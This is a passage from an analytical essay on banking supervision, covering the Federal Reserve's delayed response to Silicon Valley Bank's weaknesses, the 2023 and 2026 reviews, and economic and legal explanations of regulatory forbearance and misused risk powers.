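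Staff now discussed lowering the firm's ratings, including a cut in the holding company's governance rating to "deficient-1", the third of four levels on the scale for large firms. San Francisco supervisors, Board staff and a committee that compares large banks decided that they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because their colleagues had just rated the firm satisfactory. Board staff allowed a six-month delay for a fuller examination.

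This decision is easier to defend than most of the others. The team was waiting for specific information, which arrived in May 2022 and confirmed its suspicion. But it already had evidence that contradicted the grades. It could have lowered the liquidity grade immediately, as the San Francisco examiners proposed, and left governance for later. The bank kept its old grades for another nine months.

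### Twelve months of warnings

Supervisors began the governance examination in March 2022 and on May 31 issued three urgent findings, on the board of directors, the risk-management program and internal audit. They could have recommended an enforcement action requiring limits on risk-taking while the bank fixed these problems, but did not. The chief risk officer had left in April, and the post stayed empty until December. Supervisors knew they could cite the vacancy as a breach of the rules but, after consulting Board staff, decided not to because the bank was looking for a replacement. This was forbearance in the strict sense, though the reason had some merit.

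In June a surveillance team in Washington reported on banks with large unrealized losses and named Silicon Valley Bank among the most exposed. It warned that a large outflow of deposits could force such banks to sell at a loss. It also put the holding company on a watch list, signaling that a downgrade was likely. The examiners responsible for the bank did not change their plans.

Stricter liquidity rules applied to the bank from July, and it repeatedly failed its own stress test. The Federal Reserve's reviewers said the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. Supervisors instead accepted the bank's description of it as an "operational" problem.

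Examiners downgraded the bank in a letter on August 17, 2022, the first downgrade since at least 2017. The management and overall ratings fell to 3, governance to deficient-1, and liquidity from 1 to 2, which still meant satisfactory. In the same letter, examiners said the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed securities reduced its risk. In September the Board declared that the firm was not "well managed" and restricted its expansion into certain businesses.

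A deficient-1 grade normally leads to informal enforcement, so staff began to draft a memorandum of understanding. The draft had to pass through the San Francisco office, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the California department. Staff also held it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add to it, and they had not finalized it after more than seven months.

In October the bank's managers told supervisors that higher rates would reduce its income, after predicting the opposite earlier in the year. On November 15 examiners issued a finding that the bank's interest-rate models were unreliable. They also agreed to lower the market-risk grade to 3 but did not plan to tell the bank until the first quarter of 2023. They scheduled a full review of interest-rate risk for May 2023.

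Information also reached senior officials. On December 1 the team sent a memo to leaders in San Francisco and Washington. It reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and described what would happen if the bank had to sell securities to pay them. In January 2023 the committee for large banks reviewed the proposed grades and had no concerns, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. On February 14 staff briefed the Board of Governors on rising rates and used the bank as an example. The bank's unrealized losses had reached 110% of its capital by the previous September.

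On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when California closed the bank. The FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion.

A smaller episode shows how confidentiality can discourage action. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive was a director of the San Francisco Reserve Bank. When officials discussed the downgrade, they considered ending his appointment but feared that removing him would reveal the bank's confidential condition to the market. The Federal Reserve OIG heard no evidence that he had influenced supervision.

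### What the 31 findings were about

The bank had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had marked 12 of them as urgent. According to the list in the Federal Reserve's review, 16 of the 31 dated from 2022 or 2023, 12 from 2021, and three from 2019 or 2020.

Thirteen of the findings concerned computer systems or data, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. The draft memorandum covered the directors and managers, risk management, information technology, liquidity management, outside suppliers and internal audit, but had no separate item on interest-rate risk. If supervisors had delivered it promptly in the autumn of 2022, it might have made the bank better prepared for a run, but it would not directly have required the bank to deal with the losses on its securities.

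Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank failed in two ways that need different remedies. Supervisors identified the problems with governance and liquidity planning but escalated them too slowly. Analysts in Washington identified the interest rate problem, but the people with authority over the bank gave priority to other work.

### The reviews of 2023

Michael Barr, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, led the Federal Reserve's review, published on April 28, 2023. Its *Key Takeaways* lists four conclusions. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did identify problems, they did not do enough to get the bank to fix them quickly. The lighter rules that followed the 2018 law and a less assertive policy toward banks weakened supervision.

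The last conclusion is the most disputed. Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that under the previous vice chair, Randal Quarles, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to show due process, and to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. No written policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and from how others behaved. They collected more evidence than they would have in the past, which delayed some actions and stopped others.

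The reviewers also estimated how Silicon Valley Bank would have fared under the older rules, which required a large bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The bank would have been about 9% short of that amount in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, and would have had to respond. The older rules would also have cut its reported capital by $1.9 billion, but they did not count losses on held-to-maturity securities, where most of the damage was. The rules applied in full only above certain size limits, and the reviewers acknowledge that the bank might have managed its growth to stay below them.

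The reviewers found the root of the delays "difficult to ascertain" but suggested that the Federal Reserve's structure might have contributed. The San Francisco Fed had the formal authority to grade the bank, but in practice it sought agreement from Board staff, who also evaluated its performance. Enforcement against a bank this large needed approval from Washington. The reviewers described the resulting supervision as "too deliberative" and driven by consensus.

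Some readers doubted the account of the burden of proof from the start, including the blogger at bankregblog in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The evidence has an obvious weakness, because staff who had failed to act were anonymously blaming their inaction on their former superiors. But interviewees gave similar accounts, and records made at the time show some of the decisions they described.

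The Federal Reserve OIG reported in September 2023 and concentrated on how supervisors had done their work. It made seven recommendations, based on three findings:

- The regional program did not adapt as the bank grew. Its examiners were too few, had little experience of large banks, and relied on financial results when they graded management.
- The transfer to the large-bank program was badly organized.
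- The new team should have looked closely at rising interest rates. It concentrated on the bank's procedures, and one official told the investigators that more serious problems were emerging in the meantime.

The inspector general identified several occasions when, "with the benefit of hindsight", supervisors should have lowered a grade or acted sooner. Hindsight matters more for some of these decisions than for others. The top liquidity grade in 2019 was a debatable judgment about a bank with plenty of cash. By July 2022, however, the bank had broken a liquidity rule, and supervisors could see this at the time.

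### The outside review of 2026

Michelle Bowman, a member of the Board, objected to the first review almost immediately. In a speech published in June 2023, she complained that supervision staff had prepared it in a hurry from a few unattributed interviews, and that other Board members had no chance to contribute (Federal Reserve, 2023). Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and hired an outside firm, Starling, to examine the failure again. The Federal Reserve announced the appointment in March 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026).

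On September 18, 2026, Bowman presented the initial findings in London. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) is the fullest press account. Starling found that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the bank's weaknesses as early as March 2022. It attributed their inaction to a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners believed doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong. Uncertainty about who had the authority to decide made this worse. Bowman said that neither the 2018 law and the rules that followed nor Quarles had caused the delays. Quarles had stepped down in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent.

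Starling also commissioned a study of the bank run from Charles River Associates, a consultancy. The study found that 96% of the related social media activity came after failure was inevitable. The 2023 reviewers had said that social media had fueled the run.

The phrase "knew, or should have known" covers both failures in the bank's file, but Bowman has since given a different date for when supervisors knew. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that in October Bowman put it at least nine months before the failure. That points to June 2022, when the surveillance team issued its warning. Three months earlier, in March 2022, rates had only begun to rise and the governance examination was just starting.

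Outsiders cannot check Starling's reasoning because the Federal Reserve did not release the full report with the speech. Starling co-founder Erich Hoefer told the press that the firm could not share it without its client's permission. The published material is mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) observed in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, so it can offer a useful new reading of the evidence but not independent confirmation. Bowman relied on the findings again in a speech on November 25 and in testimony published on November 30, which EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) connects to a restructuring of supervision.

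Senate Democrats attacked both the choice of firm and the conclusions. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Bowman of hiring "what appears to be her partisan friends" and called the report an attempt to rewrite history. The Federal Reserve's inspector general had earlier received a complaint that the review might be wasteful, in a letter of July 14 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter cited reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and wanted better contract terms. Stephen Scott, who led the investigation, had already responded to doubts about its independence, telling Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, that it was about "facts, not politics". Bowman has also said that its purpose is to learn, not to assign blame.

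Both reviews have this difficulty. In 2023 Federal Reserve staff judged their own colleagues, under a vice chair who favored stricter rules than Quarles had. In 2026 a contractor reported to a vice chair who had criticized the first review and was already changing supervision. Each review reached conclusions that suited the policy of the official in charge, which is a reason to rely on the dated record where possible.

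### Which explanation fits the dates

Both diagnoses describe staff who wanted more evidence and more agreement than they needed. They differ over whether this caution was an old habit or one staff had learned since 2018.

A change in supervisory policy explains the events of 2021 fairly well. Staff abandoned the first memorandum while Quarles was in office and later said they did so because of what they expected from policymakers. The higher threshold between supervisory programs also explains why a small team of regional examiners oversaw the bank during its years of fastest growth. The generous ratings from that period then made the new team reluctant to lower them. Bowman's point about the date of Quarles's departure does not rebut this, because a policy can still have effects after the official who introduced it leaves. Even if the new rules did not delay supervisors, they may have let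 the bank hold too few liquid assets.

The events of late 2022 fit the other account better. Quarles had been gone for about a year, supervisors had formally recorded serious weaknesses, and their own procedures called for enforcement, but the draft moved slowly among four offices. Lack of staff can't explain much of the delay, since supervisors spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2019.

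It is unclear whether supervisors had long been this cautious. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that they now needed more evidence than before, which suggests a change. But the reviewers also noted that many of the problems resembled those found in earlier reviews of Federal Reserve supervision. Comparing how long supervisors took to escalate similar problems before and after 2018 would help settle the question, but neither review has published such a comparison.

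A third explanation is that examiners had enough power but used it on procedures instead of on the risks that can destroy a bank. A witness made this argument to the House Oversight Committee (2023) in May 2023, saying that examination had come to resemble management consulting. The list of findings and the inspector general's account of the large-bank team support this explanation. It explains the neglect of interest-rate risk better than either of the other diagnoses, but it does not explain the failure to act on liquidity, a core financial risk that examiners had documented by November 2021.

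### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Bowman has based new policy largely on this third explanation. In a speech that Starling summarized, Bowman argued that the old approach had led examiners and the bank to "overlook or downplay" severe interest-rate and liquidity risks, and urged supervisors to focus on material financial risks. The Federal Reserve's higher threshold for findings reflects that aim, as do the new FDIC and OCC definition and the revised CAMELS system.

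Supporters expect these changes to speed up action, because an examiner can press harder on three serious findings than on 31, and a bank cannot treat an interest-rate problem as one item in a long list. Critics expect more delay, because if staff were slow because they thought they needed more proof than they did, a stricter written test gives them a better reason to wait. Warren believes Bowman's account is meant to prepare for more deregulation, and The American Prospect (2026) published a similar criticism in March.

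The record of Silicon Valley Bank offers some support to both sides. A team told to put financial risk first would probably have examined the bank's securities by the summer of 2022, when the surveillance team had already measured the losses. But the liquidity findings of November 2021 might not have passed the new test, because deposits were still growing rapidly and examiners would have struggled to show that a poor emergency plan created a significant probability of serious harm. The August 2022 downgrade also raises a problem for the reforms. Management was the only one of the six components that examiners graded 3, so the overall grade fell because of the component whose influence the agencies want to reduce.

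Bowman has also required examination teams to send monthly reports directly to the heads of supervision, listing any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This addresses the incentive that Starling described, since an examiner can no longer keep a doubt private by doing nothing. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026) reports that she called again for faster action in a speech on November 25. But reporting a concern upward helps only if someone there decides what to do about it. Senior officials had already received the memo of December 2022, and the Board of Governors had heard the briefing in February 2023.

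The Federal Reserve is also reducing its supervision division in Washington by about 30%. Having fewer offices and reviewers might shorten the review of draft memoranda like the one for Silicon Valley Bank. But the cuts could recreate the conditions of 2018 to 2020, when the hours spent on the bank fell as its assets doubled. The 2023 reviewers suggested a special entrance examination for banks growing quickly toward a higher category, which would require experienced staff before the stricter rules apply.

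## Why an authority that sees a risk may not act

Supervisors usually know when a bank is close to failure. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examined confidential grades for US banks from 2000 to 2023. In the last year before failure, 70% of failing banks had the worst overall grade, a 5, and only 7% had a 1 or a 2. Part of this accuracy is automatic, because supervisors themselves decide when to close most banks. Over longer periods, simple financial ratios predicted failure better than the grades did. Still, ignorance of the risk seldom fully explains a late intervention.

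### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a firm is dangerous. If the authority acts and the firm was safe, the mistake costs C. If the authority holds back and the firm was dangerous, the harm is H. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and holding back has an expected cost of p × H. Acting is therefore the better choice when

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless intervention causes the public a loss of 10 units and a missed danger causes a loss of 100. The authority should then act if the probability of danger is above 10/110, or about 9%. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is 8 from acting and 20 from holding back, so the authority should act even though the intervention will prove needless in four out of five such cases.

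The official who decides bears neither of the public costs but may be blamed for a mistake. The official's threshold for acting depends only on the ratio between the blame for acting needlessly and the blame for failing to act, so an official who felt a thousandth of each public cost would still choose a threshold of 9%.

| Who decides | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly holding back | Acts when the danger exceeds |
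|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| An official whom critics blame equally for both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| An official whom critics blame 19 times more for a missed danger | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The official with the 50% threshold shows inaction bias by waiting when the risk is between 9% and 50%. The official with the 5% threshold overreaches by intervening when the risk is between 5% and 9%, where the public would prefer restraint. The formula does not imply that either error is more common, since that depends on what officials stand to lose. Most research on banks has looked for reasons why officials would wait.

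### Reputations and careers

The accounting rules that made thrifts look solvent in the 1980s also made their insurer, FSLIC, look solvent. Kane and Yu point out that FSLIC did not have to record the losses it would eventually have to pay, and that this protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. Closing a failed thrift puts a loss on the record immediately, while waiting may leave a larger loss to a successor, or no loss at all if the thrift recovers. An official concerned with reputation and career therefore counts all of C but only the part of H that comes to light before moving to the next job. If that part is a fifth, an official who otherwise weighed C and H as the public does would have a threshold of 10/30, or 33%.

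The economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a related motive in 1993, the supervisor's concern for its reputation. Outsiders can't observe how well a supervisor monitors banks, so they judge it by whether banks fail. Suppose they think a supervisor is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a given bank fails 5% of the time under a good supervisor and 20% of the time under a poor one. If the bank is closed, their estimate of the probability that the supervisor is good falls from 50% to 20%, and if it stays open, the estimate rises to 54%. A supervisor who keeps a weak bank open has some chance that outsiders never learn of the weakness, and so has a reason to close fewer banks than the public would want.

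Hiding a bank's weakness can occasionally serve the public too. If closing the bank made depositors doubt every other bank the same supervisor had approved, sound banks might fail. This risk is the justification for forbearance in some later models.

The threat of punishment by voters can lead a government to hide a bank's insolvency instead of acting on it. In the model in *Politically Robust Financial Regulation* (Agur, 2021), voters punish the government when they learn that a bank is insolvent, because their taxes pay for deposit insurance. The government, unlike the voters, can see the bank's condition, so it may let the bank keep a failed investment on its books at the original value. This hides the insolvency and gives the bank time to gamble. The gamble loses money on average, so the voters' readiness to punish leaves them worse off. More blame leads to earlier action only if people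 blame the government for letting a bank become insolvent rather than for revealing that it has. Agur suggests that a better-informed public would help, as would a regulator independent enough to ignore the pressure.

### A threat that banks do not believe

A supervisor may announce a tough policy and then find it too costly to carry out. In the model by Martynova and colleagues, the supervisor first asks weak banks to raise capital from private investors, but cannot force them to. Suppose raising it costs a bank's owners $60 million. If they refuse and the supervisor puts in public money, they bear the same cost and lose control of the bank, which they value at $20 million, for a total loss of $80 million. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, they lose nothing. The owners will comply only if they think the chance of intervention is above 60/80, or 75%.

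Suppose there are 20 weak banks, and the supervisor would rather leave two alone than bear the cost of intervening in them. The owners can work this out. Eight banks hold out and the other 12 comply. The supervisor intervenes in six of the eight, so a bank that holds out faces a chance of intervention of exactly 75%.

A more reluctant supervisor, which would leave three banks alone, faces 12 holdouts and intervenes in nine. It intervenes more often than the tougher supervisor but leaves more banks short of capital. The number of interventions can therefore be a misleading measure of toughness.

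A limited budget makes the problem worse. Suppose the tougher supervisor can afford only seven interventions. If eight banks hold out, six interventions are enough. But if all 20 hold out, the supervisor can reach only seven of them, or 35%, so each bank is better off holding out, and 13 stay weak. Either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what the banks expect of one another.

*Bank capital forbearance and serial gambling* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2020) adds an earlier stage at which banks choose their risks. A bank that expects leniency when many banks are in trouble has a reason to take the same risks as its competitors. The 2020 version also compares two official stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe downturn. In 2009 US authorities credibly threatened many banks with partial nationalization unless they raised capital. Some analysts saw the European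 test of 2010 as forbearance. The contrast fits the model, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

### Too many weak banks

If limited money causes forbearance, governments will be slower to deal with a failing bank when many other banks are weak. Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail*, tested this on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. The sample included 164 private banks, of which governments took over or closed 40. Brown and Dinç estimated the hazard rate, meaning the rate at which governments took over or closed banks that had survived until then. They allowed for some weak banks that other banks had bought first.

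The hazard rate for government takeover was about 15% to 40% higher when a country's other banks were relatively healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were relatively weak (at the 25th). A bad economy alone would not produce this pattern, since it should lead to more takeovers when banks are weak. The effect was stronger in countries with larger budget deficits, as would be expected if governments delayed takeovers because they lacked money. The banks that governments took over had been losing an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, which suggests that many had made losses for several years beforehand.

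Governments might also have waited because they feared that one closure would spread panic. Brown and Dinç found that neither a failing bank's borrowing from other banks nor whether it had a public credit rating explained the delays. They checked ratings because closing a rated bank should reveal less new information. The borrowing check is weak, however, because annual balance sheets show little about loans that often last one night. The data also cover only takeovers and closures, so governments that seemed passive may have helped or restrained banks in less visible ways.

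A shortage of examiners has a similar effect to a shortage of money. During the 2008 financial crisis, US supervisors had to spend most of their time on banks they had already identified as troubled, according to Correia and colleagues. A bank that had received a generous grade just before the crisis could therefore escape close attention for much of it.

### Elections and pressure

A bank failure hurts borrowers, employees and uninsured depositors, many of whom vote in the same place. The cost of delaying the failure comes later and falls mostly on an insurance fund. Politicians therefore have the most to gain from delay just before an election.

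In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, an earlier study of the same emerging markets, Brown and Dinç (2005) found that governments were much less likely to take over failing banks or withdraw their licences before elections than after them. The result held after controlling for the condition of the bank and the economy.

Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, looked for the same pattern in the United States, where states elect governors on different schedules. Using 1,966 bank failures between 1976 and 2010, they estimated that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. The reduction was more than twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature.

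The pattern is less clear in the raw counts. From 1976 to 2012, 850 banks and thrifts failed in the 12 months before a governor's election and 783 in the 12 months after. Outside the two big waves of failures (1986 to 1992 and 2007 to 2010), 145 failed before and 206 after. The 45% estimate thus depends heavily on how the statistical model adjusts for the crises and for each bank's condition. Liu and Ngo also found no significant difference between close races and safe ones, although a politician in a close race would seem to have more to fear from a bank failure. They suggest that politicians who face little competition gain less from a delay but can also arrange one more easily.

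In January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a thrift in Cleveland that had missed a deadline to raise capital. A local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. By the time the FDIC seized AmTrust 11 months later, the thrift's common equity had fallen to $276 million, $667 million less than a year earlier. The failure cost the FDIC's insurance fund $2 billion.

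Banks can also put pressure on a supervisor by threatening to leave. A supervisor funded by fees from the firms it oversees has a reason to keep them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the agency that had replaced the Bank Board as thrift regulator. Countrywide's previous supervisors had been scrutinizing its property appraisals and had criticized some of its riskier mortgages.

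### One bank, two examiners

Strict and lenient supervisors are usually hard to compare because banks choose their charters, and a risky bank may choose a lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the grades that federal and state examiners give the same bank. Since the mid-1990s, most state-chartered US banks in good condition have alternated between federal and state examinations every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's health, and both examiners use the same CAMELS scale. Any consistent difference between their grades must come from the examiners, or from the bank's efforts to prepare for one of them.

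Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgment. But most examinations left the bank's grade unchanged. On balance, federal examinations lowered it in about 7% of cases and state examinations raised it in about 5%.

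Agarwal and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the difference in grades arose because federal examiners were too harsh. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks repaid less of their federal bailout money, and where the FDIC had to sell the assets of troubled banks at bigger discounts. It also predicted trouble at individual banks. A bank was 40% more likely to end up with an overall grade of 4 or 5 when the past gap between its federal and state grades was one standard deviation larger. These are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the ideal level of strictness.

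Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else they measured. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job there, which is a common explanation of why regulators favour the firms they regulate.

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to measure the effect of strict supervision in a crisis. Banks that happened to have a federal examiner in charge as the 2008 crisis began recognized more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average probability was 3.4%. Most of the extra failures were closures of banks that a more lenient supervisor would have allowed to continue. Strict supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and the insurer's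 losses were lower by about 9% of the banks' assets, compared with an average loss of 23%.

All these banks were fairly small, but *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) found similar leniency toward large European banks. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their core capital ratio to 9%, up from a minimum of 5%, but left national supervisors to approve how they did it. Between 2010 and 2012, the average bank in this group increased its regulatory capital by 16.2% but its book equity by only 6.1%. More than half of the increase came from smaller deductions for items such as goodwill, which do little to absorb losses. Banks inflated their capital more in countries where supervisors had more discretion and where credit seemed likely to tighten. Measures of the banks' riskiness did not improve.

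### When several people must agree

Officials can wait too long as a group even if each of them correctly weighs the harm to the public. The person who proposes an intervention takes most of the blame if it is a mistake, but everyone involved shares the blame for doing nothing. Suppose a mistaken intervention does 10 units of harm and a missed danger does 100. If the proposer takes all the blame for a mistaken intervention and four officials equally share the blame for a missed danger, each official weighs 10 units against 25 instead of 100. An official will then propose action only if the probability of danger is above 29% (10/35), rather than 9% (10/110).

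Requiring several approvals makes action even less likely. If each of four offices approves 80% of the justified proposals it receives, only 41% get through all four. The unfinished Silicon Valley Bank memorandum also needed approval from four offices.

Splitting a bank's supervision between agencies causes similar problems. Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008 in the largest US bank failure to date. The OTS was its main supervisor, and the FDIC insured its deposits. A congressional investigation cited by Agarwal and colleagues attributed the failure largely to delays caused by the two agencies' inconsistent supervision.

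But adding a second supervisor does not always weaken supervision. Federal and state examiners both oversaw state-chartered banks continuously until they began to take turns. After that, the banks' grades improved relative to those of similar banks outside the rotation, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a loss of strictness. The number of supervisors seems to matter less than whether the strictest one can act without waiting for the others.

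### Why courts review action more readily

A US bank can appeal a cease-and-desist order to a federal court, but someone who thinks the supervisor should have issued one usually can't challenge the failure to act there. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved, and they sued when it refused.

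The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. It reasoned that such a refusal involves priorities and limited resources, which the agency understands better than a court does. The Court added that an agency uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property when it declines to act, and that an enforcement action gives judges something definite to examine. Congress can override the presumption by limiting the agency's discretion by law. The Court left open what should happen if an agency abandoned its responsibilities altogether.

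EU law allows challenges both to an authority's decisions and to its failures to act, but the second kind is much harder to bring. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it. Under Article 265, which covers failure to act, the applicant must first call on the institution to act and give it two months to respond. If the institution states its position, even by refusing, the applicant generally can't proceed under Article 265. The applicant can try to have the refusal annulled, but outsiders seldom have the right to bring such a case. An action under Article 265 also requires a legal duty to act, which a discretionary power rarely creates.

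Depositors who had lost money in a German bank and blamed poor supervision met a similar obstacle in the *Peter Paul* case of 2004. The European Court of Justice held that EU banking directives gave depositors no right to have supervisors act in their interest, and allowed Germany to provide that its supervisor worked only for the general public.

There are good reasons for courts to review intervention more readily than inaction. An order restricts an identifiable firm, whereas a court that reviewed inaction would have to second-guess how an agency divides its time among thousands of firms. But this difference makes acting wrongly riskier for an official without doing the same for waiting. A mistaken intervention can end in a public defeat, as when a judge overturned US regulators' designation of the insurer MetLife. Legislatures and inspectors general investigate inaction, but mostly after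 a disaster, so an official who waits may never have to explain the decision if no disaster follows.

### When waiting is right

The 9% threshold applies when the authority must decide now and will learn nothing more. Suppose that a reliable test will reveal in three months whether the firm is dangerous, and that only a tenth of the harm would occur before then. The expected harm from waiting for the result is p × 10 instead of p × 100. If the authority can't undo an intervention, the expected harm from acting at once is still (1 − p) × 10. The threshold for acting immediately therefore rises to 10/20, or 50%. A public-spirited authority would then use the same threshold as the official whom critics blame equally for both mistakes.

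If the authority can instead impose a temporary restriction that prevents the harm, and a safe firm would lose only 1 unit from it over the three months, the threshold for imposing it is 1/11, or 9% again. An authority that rejects such a restriction while it waits for information needs some other justification.

A single decision to wait therefore reveals little about the motive, but later behaviour can reveal more. A patient authority acts on the result when it arrives. If the result never arrives and nothing else is on the way, the patient authority's threshold falls back to 9%, while the self-protective official's stays at 50%. A written record helps to tell them apart if it states what information is missing, when it is due and how the authority will respond to each possible result.

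Across many cases, elections offer the clearest test, because their dates do not indicate whether a bank will recover. The examiner study is nearly as informative. State examiners' more generous grades predicted later trouble, which they should not have done if the examiners' patience was justified by knowing local borrowers better than federal examiners do. The delays that Brown and Dinç found in weak banking systems are harder to interpret, because a government might reasonably expect many banks to recover together when the economy improves.

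Acting also does more harm in a crisis. Correia and colleagues found that banks under stricter supervision after 2008 cut all types of lending, including business loans, which had lower default rates. They conclude that some temporary forbearance can be the best policy when credit is scarce. In the threshold, C rises when many banks would cut lending at once, so a supervisor should want stronger evidence before acting. This reasoning, rather than local pressure, may partly explain why state examiners are lenient in areas of high unemployment. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examinations had no effect on loan growth between 1996 and 2010, so the harm to borrowers may be confined to crises.

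## When risk powers are used wrongly

Officials who fear a public defeat have a reason to wait, and such defeats do happen. An authority can misuse a risk power in three ways. It can make an honest error by acting in good faith on a mistaken view of the danger. It can rely on weak reasoning, where the danger may be real but the authority has not shown that it is. Or it can act for an improper purpose, using the power to pursue something the law does not allow it to pursue that way, such as silencing a critic. Better evidence reduces honest errors, and a duty to give reasons exposes weak reasoning, but neither does much about an official who decides first and looks for a justification afterwards.

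### Honest error: the Hamburg cucumbers

In May 2011 a strain of E. coli that eventually killed about 50 people was spreading in northern Germany. On May 26 Hamburg's health authority announced that it had identified cucumbers from Spain as a source. Its laboratory had detected harmful E. coli on some of them but had not finished identifying the strain. Five days later, tests showed that it was not the strain making people ill. In June investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts from a German farm. By then Spanish growers had estimated their losses at about €200 million a week.

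The growers thought Hamburg should have waited for the final test. Officials replied that people were falling ill every day and that contaminated cucumbers were a hazard anyway. The officials have the better argument on timing, because a needless warning is not automatically overreach when a missed danger could kill people. Their wording is harder to defend, because they could have advised people to avoid cucumbers while tests continued, without naming a source.

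Bank supervisors seldom find out for certain whether an intervention was necessary. If they make a bank raise capital and it survives, nobody learns whether it would have survived without the order.

### Weak reasoning: the MetLife ruling

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. If a nonbank company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability, the council can designate the company for supervision by the Federal Reserve under stricter standards. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the largest US life insurer. MetLife sued, and on March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set the designation aside.

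Collyer agreed that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate, but she found three faults in its analysis.

- The council had departed from its own guidance without saying so. In 2012 it had listed six factors to consider. Three of them, including size, concerned the damage a company's failure would do, and the other three, including debt, concerned how vulnerable the company was to failing. In MetLife's case the council assumed that the company was already in distress and asked only about the damage.
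- It had not estimated the damage. The council added up what other firms stood to lose if MetLife failed, but did not work out how large their losses would actually be or how those losses would harm the wider economy.
- It had ignored the cost of designation to MetLife, which argued that the extra burden could itself make the company weaker.

The government defended the assumption of distress by pointing to the statute, which is concerned with what would happen if a company were in distress. Few people had predicted the near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008, so a council required to estimate the probability of failure might never act. The government also argued that nobody can forecast the course of a panic precisely, and that Congress had not listed cost to the company among the factors to consider.

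This defense is fairly strong on the statute but weaker on the council's own guidance, because an agency may change its guidance only if it acknowledges and explains the change. It is weakest on the missing estimate, because the size of even a worst case can be estimated. The council was partly unlucky on cost, because Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided six months after the designation.

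Collyer found that the council had failed to justify its conclusion, not that MetLife was safe, but the company still escaped the extra duties. The government appealed, and the next administration dropped the case in January 2018 before a higher court settled the matter. The council added likelihood and cost to its guidance in 2019 and removed them in 2023.

### Contested purpose: reputation risk

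In 1995 guidance, the Federal Reserve told examiners to consider reputation risk, the chance that bad publicity about a bank, "whether true or not", would drive away customers, reduce revenue or lead to lawsuits. Almost any unpopular customer could create such a risk, so examiners had a reason to object to customers who were breaking no law.

In 2011 the FDIC published a list of merchants it associated with high-risk payments, which included payday lenders and sellers of firearms and tobacco. Two years later the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts under pressure from examiners. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had played little part in the operation, but that the list had created the impression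 that it wanted banks to avoid those businesses. Cryptocurrency firms made a similar complaint after the FDIC asked roughly two dozen banks in 2022 and 2023 to pause or hold back on crypto activities.

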